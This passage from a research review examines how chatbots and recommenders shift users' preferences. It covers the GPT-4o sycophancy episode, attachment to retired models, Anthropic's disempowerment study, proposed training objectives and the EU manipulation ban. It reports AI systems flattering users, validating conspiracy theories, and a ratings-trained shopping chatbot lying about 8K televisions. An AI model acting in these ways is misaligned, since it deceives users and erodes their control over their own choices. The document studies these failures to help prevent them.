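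The episode is good evidence that a company can ship a sycophantic model while its users' ratings look fine, as the simulated thumbs-up training had suggested. It provides almost no evidence about whether users' preferences changed, because the update was live for only a few days and users' existing liking for agreement would explain the ratings.

### When a familiar chatbot disappears

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and many users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a study of 1,482 of their posts. Posts that presented the switch as forced were more likely to demand rights and fair treatment, but grief or attachment appeared in roughly 13% to 17% of posts regardless of how coercive the writer considered the change. Much of the protest was therefore about losing a choice, which people can resent without being attached to the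 model. For others the loss was personal, and one user wrote of a companion called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o.

*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues compared this update with an earlier one at Replika, an app for AI companions. In February 2023, Replika abruptly removed erotic role-play after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about children. The researchers classified 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each update. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. Users of both described their chatbot as "gone" or as having become someone else. Among posts about this kind of loss, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, with terms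 such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

Nobody can be attached to a particular companion before meeting it, so this attachment must have formed during use. It is plausibly an induced preference shift, compared with never having used the chatbot. But people who chose Replika may already have been looking for a relationship. ChatGPT offers better evidence of a shift because most people come to it for other things. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by Pataranutaporn and colleagues of a Reddit forum for people with AI partners. The analysis found that several of them had started with practical tasks and become attached without intending to.

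People don't seem to need a false belief about a chatbot to be hurt by losing it. *“Death” of a Chatbot* (2026) quotes a Reddit user who knew that a lost companion was "just lines of code" and still felt broken. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) describes users who try to preserve a companion by writing instructions to restore its behaviour after an update, or by moving it to another company's chatbot. This effort is better evidence of what they want than an angry post.

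A complaint about an update can also come from someone whose preferences never changed. GPT-5 was reportedly colder than its predecessor, so a user who had always liked warmth would have reason to object. To isolate the effect of use, researchers could let newcomers and long-standing users try both models without labels. If long-standing users favoured the old model much more than newcomers did, familiarity would be a more likely explanation than warmth, although people who stay with a chatbot for years probably liked it more to begin with.

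The Reddit figures are also weak because upset people post more. If 13 of every 100 posts are negative and the number of negative posts quadruples while the rest stay the same, the negative share rises to 37%, even if most users never noticed the update. De Freitas acknowledges that Reddit users are unrepresentative, and suspects the reactions come partly from the people and partly from how companies design the apps.

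"Attachment" may also be too strong a word for some of this. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI chatbots* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies, which concluded that people form meaningful bonds with chatbots and robots, but that the evidence doesn't show attachment in the psychological sense or a distinct addiction. The review is a reason not to read every sad post as a sign of dependency, but a preference can change without attachment or addiction, so it isn't evidence against an induced shift.

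Users asked for the old model back, which puts a company that trains on preferences in an awkward position. If their preferences are fixed, restoring the model gives them what they want, but if months of using it produced the preference, the company is satisfying a demand that its own product created. Either way, the April update can't have been the main cause, because people had used it for only a few days.

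### Ratings and regret in conversations with Claude

Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations, mostly with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, that could leave a person worse at running her own life. They call this disempowerment, and it has three forms: a person comes to believe something false, makes value judgements that aren't really hers, or acts against her own values. The second form is the closest to a change in preference.

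The researchers used language models to screen and grade 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. A conversation counted as severe if, for example, Claude confirmed a delusion or the user left moral judgement entirely to it. Anthropic reports severe cases in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for false beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Moderate or severe cases made up around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but under 1% of those about software development. These figures are rough because, although the grading model came within one level of human graders more than 95% of the time, the scale has only four levels.

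The rates measure potential, because a conversation rarely shows what the user did next. In the few that do, some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then returned and wrote "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition. Others adopted conspiracy theories that Claude had validated, and some ended relationships or confronted people over them. Most of this second group said they still believed the theories and expressed no regret.

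The researchers also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three forms had a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The researchers found the same pattern across subject areas, so differences in how people rate subjects such as personal advice and coding don't fully explain it.

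The share of positive ratings was well below average where there were signs that a user had acted against her values or adopted a value judgement that wasn't hers, but above average where she had adopted a false belief. The sample doesn't follow anyone from a first rating to a second, so it can't show whether people like these conversations at first and regret them later. The low share is also partly a result of the method, because the graders often identified such cases by the user's expressions of regret, and a user who has just expressed regret to Claude is unlikely to give it a thumbs-up. The result for false beliefs is more informative. It suggests that a company can't use ratings to detect a harm that the user hasn't recognised, however long it waits to collect them.

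Regret doesn't always mean that the action was out of character, either. Someone may send a message that expresses exactly what she feels and then regret the argument it causes. "It wasn't me" is therefore better evidence that the message conflicted with her values than "I regretted it instantly".

The ratings don't show that Claude gave anyone a new desire to defer to it. Users nearly always asked for the verdict or the script themselves, and Sharma and colleagues say the ratings may reflect a robust human desire to defer. In the sample of 1.5 million, they found no confirmed case of a user making a value judgement that conflicted with their own values. They note that their method would miss most such cases, because a person whose values have changed may see nothing to complain about.

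Whether training amplifies these ratings depends on the reward model. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts that invited a disempowering answer, had Claude draft up to 32 answers to each, and selected the one scored highest by a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The selected answers were disempowering about as often as the drafts in general, so the reward model neither encouraged such answers, as users' raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings might have done, nor discouraged them. The grading was noisy, and sometimes depended on whether Claude had added a phrase like "but you know best" to otherwise identical advice.

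In the rated sample, disempowerment potential became more common over the year, rising sharply around June 2025. Chatbot use could have gradually made people more willing to hand over decisions. The increase could also have occurred because more vulnerable people started rating conversations, users became more open about their problems, or better models left fewer technical failures to complain about. The researchers examined each conversation in isolation, so they can't tell whether the same people changed or different people joined the sample.

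### Rare cases and missing baselines

Only records on this scale contain enough of the rarest of these events to study. A trial in which 2,000 people each had 20 conversations would produce 40,000 conversations. At a rate of 1 in 6,000, about seven would show severe potential for actions against the user's values, too few to compare two versions of a chatbot. Trial organisers also choose the topics and stop after a few weeks, whereas the people in company records brought their own problems and used the chatbot for as long as they liked.

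Apart from Meta's test, these records have no comparison group, so researchers have to build one afterwards. Aalto University describes a study that compared Replika users' Reddit posts with those of comparison groups. The Replika users' posts were increasingly about relationships and contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. The researchers also interviewed 18 people with AI companions, who often said they had turned to them while lonely, grieving or going through a break-up. Researchers have to match people on troubles like these, which may never appear in their earlier posts, or they will attribute the effects of a break-up to the app.

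Random assignment avoids that problem, and researchers can use it with people who already rely on a chatbot. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for 14 days or one day. Most used AI mainly for practical work. Compared with the one-day group, the 14-day group became slightly less lonely, met more people in person and spent more time socialising. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after they had gone back to AI.

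Participants said they had asked other people for help with tasks they would normally have given a chatbot. They may have rediscovered that they liked asking people, or they may have had no alternative for two weeks. Zhao and colleagues measured loneliness and social contact, but not what people wanted. They could have tested whether going without the chatbot changed that preference by asking both groups, before the break and a month after it, whether they would rather take a problem to a colleague or to ChatGPT.

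## Proposals for judging and limiting preference change

A good teacher gives students a taste for subjects they used to find dull, and friends pass on their taste in music and sometimes their politics. People also try to change their own tastes. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, mention that one of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, to avoid missing out on dishes that contain them. Institutions change people's preferences deliberately, as in Kanwal and Tran's examples of moral education and public health work against smoking.

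A ban on AI systems changing people's preferences would exclude much of what people want from these systems. Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out that influence may be the main value of an AI tutor or a therapy chatbot. The ban would also be hard to apply to recommenders, since even random recommendations can shift people's tastes. The harder task is to decide which changes are acceptable, or at least to limit the damage from those that aren't.

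### Two Alices

It is hard to decide which of a person's conflicting preferences an AI should follow, even when the AI hasn't influenced them. In the simplest version of one example, Alice asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, then later tells it to ignore that and order fast food, without the assistant having influenced her at all. If it refuses, it overrules what she wants now, but if it agrees, her original request was worthless.

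In the other version, the assistant soothed her worries until she was content to eat badly. Some made-up scores for a week of each kind of treatment show how far apart the two Alices are:

| | Encourage healthy meals | Soothe her and order fast food | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried Alice | 5 | −20 | 0 |
| Soothed Alice | −5 | 10 | 0 |

Suppose one week of soothing permanently turns worried Alice into soothed Alice, and she would otherwise stay worried. Worried Alice would give ten weeks of encouragement 50 points and ten weeks of soothing −200. Soothed Alice would give the encouragement −50 points and the soothing 100.

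### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer could give a system when a person's preferences may change.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Influence it rewards | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Changes that raise her later scores | Over a long horizon, her early objections count for little |
| Final reward | The person at the end, judging everything | Anything that leaves her approving | Her earlier selves have no say |
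| Initial reward | The person at the start | Changes that serve her starting goals, or that keep her as she was | It locks in old preferences and can make her later self miserable |
| Natural-shift reward | The person she would have become without the system | Changes that serve those preferences | It can't recognise an improvement on that path, and may still reward unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, provided her preferences develop as they would have without the system | None | It often leaves the system nothing useful to do |
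| Myopic reward | The person now, for the next step only | Anything that pays off at once, such as clickbait | It makes systems less capable, and it is hard to tell whether a system is truly myopic |
| Privileged reward | The version of the person that the designer considers correct | Changes that serve that version's preferences | Someone has to choose the version |
| ParetoUD | Every version of the person that could arise | Only changes that every version scores at least as highly as inaction | It may permit nothing but inaction |

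The "UD" in ParetoUD stands for unambiguous desirability, which means that every possible version of the person scores the system's behaviour at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the options that meet this condition, the system must choose one for which no alternative is better for one version of the person without being worse for another.

With the scores above, soothing Alice from the first week earns −20 + 9 × 10 = 70 points under real-time reward, against 50 for encouragement. Under final reward, the gap widens to 100 against 50. Carroll and colleagues liken final reward to the usual way of training chatbots, because raters judge an answer after reading it. Unless developers take precautions, training may teach the chatbot to win the rater over by any available means, including flattery.

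Initial, natural-shift, constrained and myopic reward all favour encouraging Alice. That answer looks right, but it depends on the preferences she started with. If an advertising campaign had already soothed her before she first used the assistant, all four would have it order fast food every week. Privileged reward could favour either course, depending on which version of Alice the designer trusts.

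Under ParetoUD, the assistant would do nothing, even though worried Alice asked for its help. Soothed Alice, who doesn't exist yet, vetoes encouragement, and worried Alice vetoes soothing. No mixture satisfies them both, because worried Alice would want at least four weeks of encouragement for each week of soothing, and soothed Alice would accept at most two.

### Why no objective works everywhere

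Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either encourage unwanted influence or make the system too cautious. If an objective counts the scores of a person the system has changed, the system can do better by turning the person into someone who scores generously. If those scores are ignored, a change for the better can't be counted as one. Requiring every version of the person to agree avoids both problems but gives each version a veto.

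More data about Alice wouldn't remove the difficulty, because the analysis already assumes that the designer knows how each version of her would score everything and what would turn one version into another. The designer still has to decide which version's preferences to follow, and can't do that from the scores, just as one couldn't use them to distinguish Bob's conspiracy videos from Diana's personal trainer.

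This conclusion rests on toy examples, which prove that each objective can fail but don't show that it would fail often. Someone may also propose a ninth objective that does better. Kanwal and Tran expect ParetoUD to recommend inaction in many real situations, but whether it does depends on how sharply the versions of a person disagree. If soothed Alice were indifferent to encouragement and scored it 0, the assistant could encourage her every week, and doing nothing would no longer qualify.

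Carroll and colleagues also suggest that an assistant may not need an optimal objective. People help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of which wishes should count. Similarly, countries hold elections even though theorists have proved that no method of combining different people's preferences meets every reasonable requirement. An assistant might be good enough if most people find its compromises acceptable.

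This reply is sensible, but it works better for friends than for systems trained to raise a score. A friend is one influence among many and usually gains little from changing someone. Training selects for whatever scores well, and in the simulations by Williams and colleagues the resulting systems got around both safety data and filters. Carroll and colleagues themselves warn that commercial incentives will often conflict with users' wellbeing. An acceptable compromise therefore needs some protection against the optimiser, and most of the practical proposals are meant to provide it.

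### Asking people how they want to change

Franklin and colleagues propose that whether a preference change is permissible should depend partly on the person's meta-preferences, which are preferences about her own preferences, such as wishing she didn't have a prejudice. Clicks don't reveal such wishes. Ashton and Franklin distinguish a plain pleasure from a guilty one, which a person enjoys while wishing she didn't. A recommender that records only what she watches will treat the two alike. Ashton and Franklin add that having a guilty pleasure doesn't mean wanting to lose it, so a system would also need information about what she wants to like in future.

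They propose that a recommender tell users how an item might change their preferences and ask for consent before showing it, much as film classification warns viewers about a film's content. They also suggest showing users what the system has inferred about them. If it has inferred that someone likes 1970s musicals, she could confirm or reject this, and the system would treat a rejected inference as an anomaly instead of a new taste. Such controls would probably be popular, since participants in *PRISM-X* were much more comfortable telling a chatbot what they wanted than having it infer this.

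Ashton and Franklin didn't test either idea. To ask for consent, the system would have to predict how an item will affect a person, whereas a film classifier only has to describe what is in the film. Frequent requests would also tire people, and many would probably agree without reading them.

Alice's request to her assistant was itself a user control. If she can cancel it at any time, her later preferences override her earlier ones. Otherwise, she remains bound by the request. A compromise would be to make her wait a few days before a cancellation takes effect, which would protect her from a passing craving but not from an assistant that had spent months soothing her.

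The most serious objection, which Ashton and Franklin raise themselves, is that a system could change people's meta-preferences and then obtain their consent. They think meta-preferences would be harder to change than ordinary preferences. A nearby fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy, though a chronic illness might change that wish too. It is not known how easily a recommender could change meta-preferences. Alice's assistant seems to have changed hers, because by the end she no longer minded eating badly.

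Franklin and colleagues note that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference. A person who vaguely wishes she preferred opera may be happy with pop music, and a recommender that gave her wish too much weight would annoy her.

### Removing the reward for influence

A designer could avoid ranking preferences by making sure the system gains nothing from changing them. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of the world "delicate" if its desired state is hard to specify and deliberately influencing it could easily do harm. A user's preferences are their main example. Their method rewards a system only for effects that don't pass through the delicate part.

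They illustrate path-specific objectives with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point and the short route 10, but a person is standing on the short route, beside a river. An ordinary optimiser pushes the person into the river and takes the short route. An agent with a path-specific objective scores each plan as if the person would stay on the short route whatever the agent did. Pushing the person then gains nothing, so the agent takes the long route. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short route.

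For a recommender, let $U(a, Z)$ be the engagement it would get from action $a$ if the user's preferences developed along the path $Z$. Ordinary training maximises $U(a, Z_a)$, where $Z_a$ is the path that results from the action itself. The path-specific version maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,U(a, Z_{\bar a})\,\big],$$

where $Z_{\bar a}$ is the path her preferences would have taken under a default action $\bar a$, such as a random recommendation. Converting Bob would then gain the system nothing, as with a frozen reward model. Carroll and colleagues accordingly place this method under natural-shift reward.

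No experiment can measure this quantity directly over several steps, because it combines the results of one action with the preferences the user would have had after a different one. Designers have to simulate the default path, assume a rule for it, or hold the user's current preferences fixed.

Farquhar and colleagues tried all three versions in the toy news recommender built by Krueger and colleagues. Each slowed the drift in users' interests, lost little accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time. Context swapping, the remedy Krueger and colleagues had proposed, reduced drift at first but increased it by the end.

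None of the three stopped the drift, since even random recommendations shift interests in this simulation. Farquhar and colleagues accept that removing the incentive is safe only if unintended influence is mostly harmless. They compare the ideal case to a puzzle box, which opens when pressed in the right places but withstands any amount of fumbling. They suggest that political views may be like that. But if the content that most interests a user also radicalises her, a recommender could radicalise her even with no incentive to change her views.

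The method also gives a recommender no incentive to bring about changes a person would welcome, such as a new taste she wants to acquire, so it suits a news feed better than a tutor.

### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran would limit the size of the change directly, whatever the system's incentives. They compare a person's expected preferences under the system, $\pi$, with her expected preferences under a baseline, $\pi_0$:

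$$\Delta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big), \qquad \sum_t \Delta(t) \le B, \qquad \Delta(t) \le \delta_{\max}.$$

Here $\theta_t$ is her preferences at time $t$, $d$ is a measure of distance, $B$ is the total influence budget and $\delta_{\max}$ is the limit for each step. The safe-shift penalty that Carroll and colleagues tested on simulated users is a less strict version of this idea, because it penalizes distance from a baseline without forbidding it.

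Kanwal and Tran describe $\delta_{\max}$ as a limit on the speed of change, but their formulas limit how far the person can be from the baseline at any one time. With a limit of 2 points, a recommender could move her liking for a band by 2 points overnight without breaking the rule, while one that moved it by a tenth of a point each week would break it in the twenty-first week. Limiting how much that distance can grow from one step to the next would be closer to a speed limit.

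A lasting change uses some of the total budget at every step, so a gap of 1 point that lasts ten weeks uses as much of the budget as a gap of 5 points that lasts two. Since $\Delta$ compares averages, a recommender equally likely to push someone to the far left or the far right could leave her expected position in the centre and use none of the budget.

These faults look fixable, but choosing the numbers and the baseline is harder. Kanwal and Tran leave the budget, the limit, the distance measure and the baseline open, and haven't tested the scheme. They suggest that the right baseline for an AI tutor might be a human tutor. They concede that no intervention would be the wrong baseline for someone whose preferences are already developing harmfully, as in addiction, because a budget could then prevent the system from helping.

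A limit on distance treats good and bad changes alike, so they combine it with other constraints. One forbids a system from increasing factual errors in the beliefs that shape a person's preferences. This would stop the assistant from soothing Alice by telling her that fast food is harmless, but not from making her care less about a risk she understands. Another requires the person to endorse, at the end, how things went. Once contented, Alice would do so, so this constraint has the same weakness as final reward.

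Kanwal and Tran propose that the requirements become stricter as a system's influence grows. Under their proposal, a companion that remembers someone for years would need much tighter limits than a tool that person uses once.

### Ratings after the consequences

Another group of proposals changes when people give their ratings. At the end of a conversation, a user's rating depends partly on what she expects to happen next, and a chatbot can raise her expectations by exaggerating. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) therefore use a language model to simulate what follows from the user's decision, and the evaluator rates the chatbot's advice after seeing that outcome.

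The simulation doesn't have to be perfect to avoid rewarding deception. If the model that produces the outcome never sees what the chatbot claimed, the chatbot can't improve the outcome by making false claims. Errors in the simulation may still make the training less useful.

Liang and colleagues tested the method mainly on shopping advice. A purchase that failed to meet the shopper's requirement scored −1, and no purchase scored 0. A suitable purchase scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when a suitable one cost $400 scored 0.8. When they trained a small Llama model on immediate ratings from a simulated shopper, satisfaction rose but the purchase score fell below zero. In one example, a shopper needed an 8K television and none of those on offer had 8K resolution. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings said that two did, while the one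 trained with simulated outcomes told the truth.

Two hundred people then used one of two chatbots in an imaginary shop. The regret rate is based on whether buyers chose to return the product.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
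| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at the first row would have seen almost no difference between an honest chatbot and a deceptive one. The results are good evidence that delayed ratings can expose deception. But each shopper was given a fixed requirement, so the outcome corrected a false belief. If the chatbot had persuaded a shopper that she didn't need 8K, she might have been just as satisfied afterwards, like the Claude users who acted on conspiracy theories and expressed no regret.

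Collecting ratings after real consequences is harder, because they arrive at unpredictable times. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension that prompts people to rate a chatbot's advice, then prompts them again when something related happens. For example, a booking confirmation could lead someone to reconsider the travel advice she received. In a two-week trial with eight people, the extension captured 182 conversations and collected follow-up ratings for 71 of them.

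Trust in the advice mostly fell between the two ratings. Participants attributed this more to checking other sources and reconsidering their options than to the passage of time. With eight people, several qualities to rate and a p-value of 0.045, the result could easily be due to chance. The extension also can't show that anyone acted on the advice. The trial mainly shows that collecting such ratings is feasible, and Gebreegziabher and colleagues didn't use them to train a model.

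### Judging an assistant by its role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the search for the right preferences to satisfy starts from a mistake. In their view, a preference comes from a person's values and reasons, and has authority only because of them. A developer who trains a system to satisfy the preference itself has no good way to decide what the system should do when that preference changes.

One proposal is for the assistant to serve the preferences a person would have if she were better informed. If Alice gave up healthy food because she misread a medical test, the assistant could act on what she would want after reading it correctly. But she may fully understand the risks and care less about them than she used to. If she was as well informed before the change as after it, the proposal doesn't help the assistant choose between her old and new preferences.

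Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning each system with standards that suit its role. They argue that chatbot training already works partly this way, because developers ask raters whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, rather than what the raters want for themselves. The raters' comparisons then serve as evidence about a standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept ordinary preference learning for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people can usually weigh cost against comfort fairly easily.

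A general assistant would be held to the standard of a good assistant, one that admits uncertainty about what a person wants, helps her make hard choices without making them for her, and lets her values change without manipulating or restricting them. When Alice asks for fast food, the assistant might remind her of her earlier request, ask whether she has reconsidered, and then accept her answer.

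By this standard, soothing Alice to make her easier to satisfy would be a failure, however content she became. This is an advantage over the objectives that count her later scores, but it holds only if the assistant isn't influencing the people who judge it. Users of Chatbot Arena often preferred misplaced validation on moral questions, so a developer who let users define good assistance could end up rewarding flattery again.

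The standard also bans manipulation, so someone still has to distinguish manipulation from acceptable influence. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction isn't obvious. They want the people affected by each kind of system to negotiate its standards, as societies do with other social and legal norms.

### What European law prohibits

The European Union's AI Act contains one such rule, a ban on harmful manipulation. According to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the ban applies to a practice only if it meets all of these conditions. Someone must sell, deploy or use an AI system that employs subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The aim or effect must be to materially distort people's behaviour, and the practice must cause harm or be reasonably likely to.

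According to the copy of the Act published by the software company INNOQ, a technique distorts behaviour only if it appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and so leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. The European Commission's *Recital 29*, which explains the purpose of the ban, refers to significant harms, particularly to physical or psychological health or to financial interests.

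According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the Commission first proposed banning only subliminal techniques, and lawmakers added manipulative and deceptive ones after amendments from the European Parliament. The ban also covers unintended manipulation, so a company couldn't defend a manipulative chatbot just by showing that training had produced the behaviour by accident.

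In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, written while lawmakers were still negotiating the text, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) urged them to ban the purposeful manipulation of preferences as well as behaviour. They warned that a system could distort someone's preferences and cause harmful behaviour much later, which a ban focused on behaviour might miss. The final ban still refers to behaviour, so a change in preferences matters only through the decisions and harm that follow from it.

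The ban could plausibly cover an assistant that damaged Alice's health by deceiving her about her diet. It probably wouldn't cover a companion chatbot that openly and gradually led someone to prefer its company to her friends', unless a regulator could identify a manipulative technique, an impaired decision and significant harm.

The 2023 proposal would have covered more of these cases, but it would have been difficult to enforce. Its definition of a preference included unconscious likes and dislikes, and so covered most of what advertising tries to affect. A regulator would also have needed to show that a preference had changed from some baseline, which even researchers running randomised trials have struggled to do. Decisions are easier to prove because they leave records, but if a rule relies on them, a company could cultivate a preference for years before anyone made a decision a regulator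 could cite.
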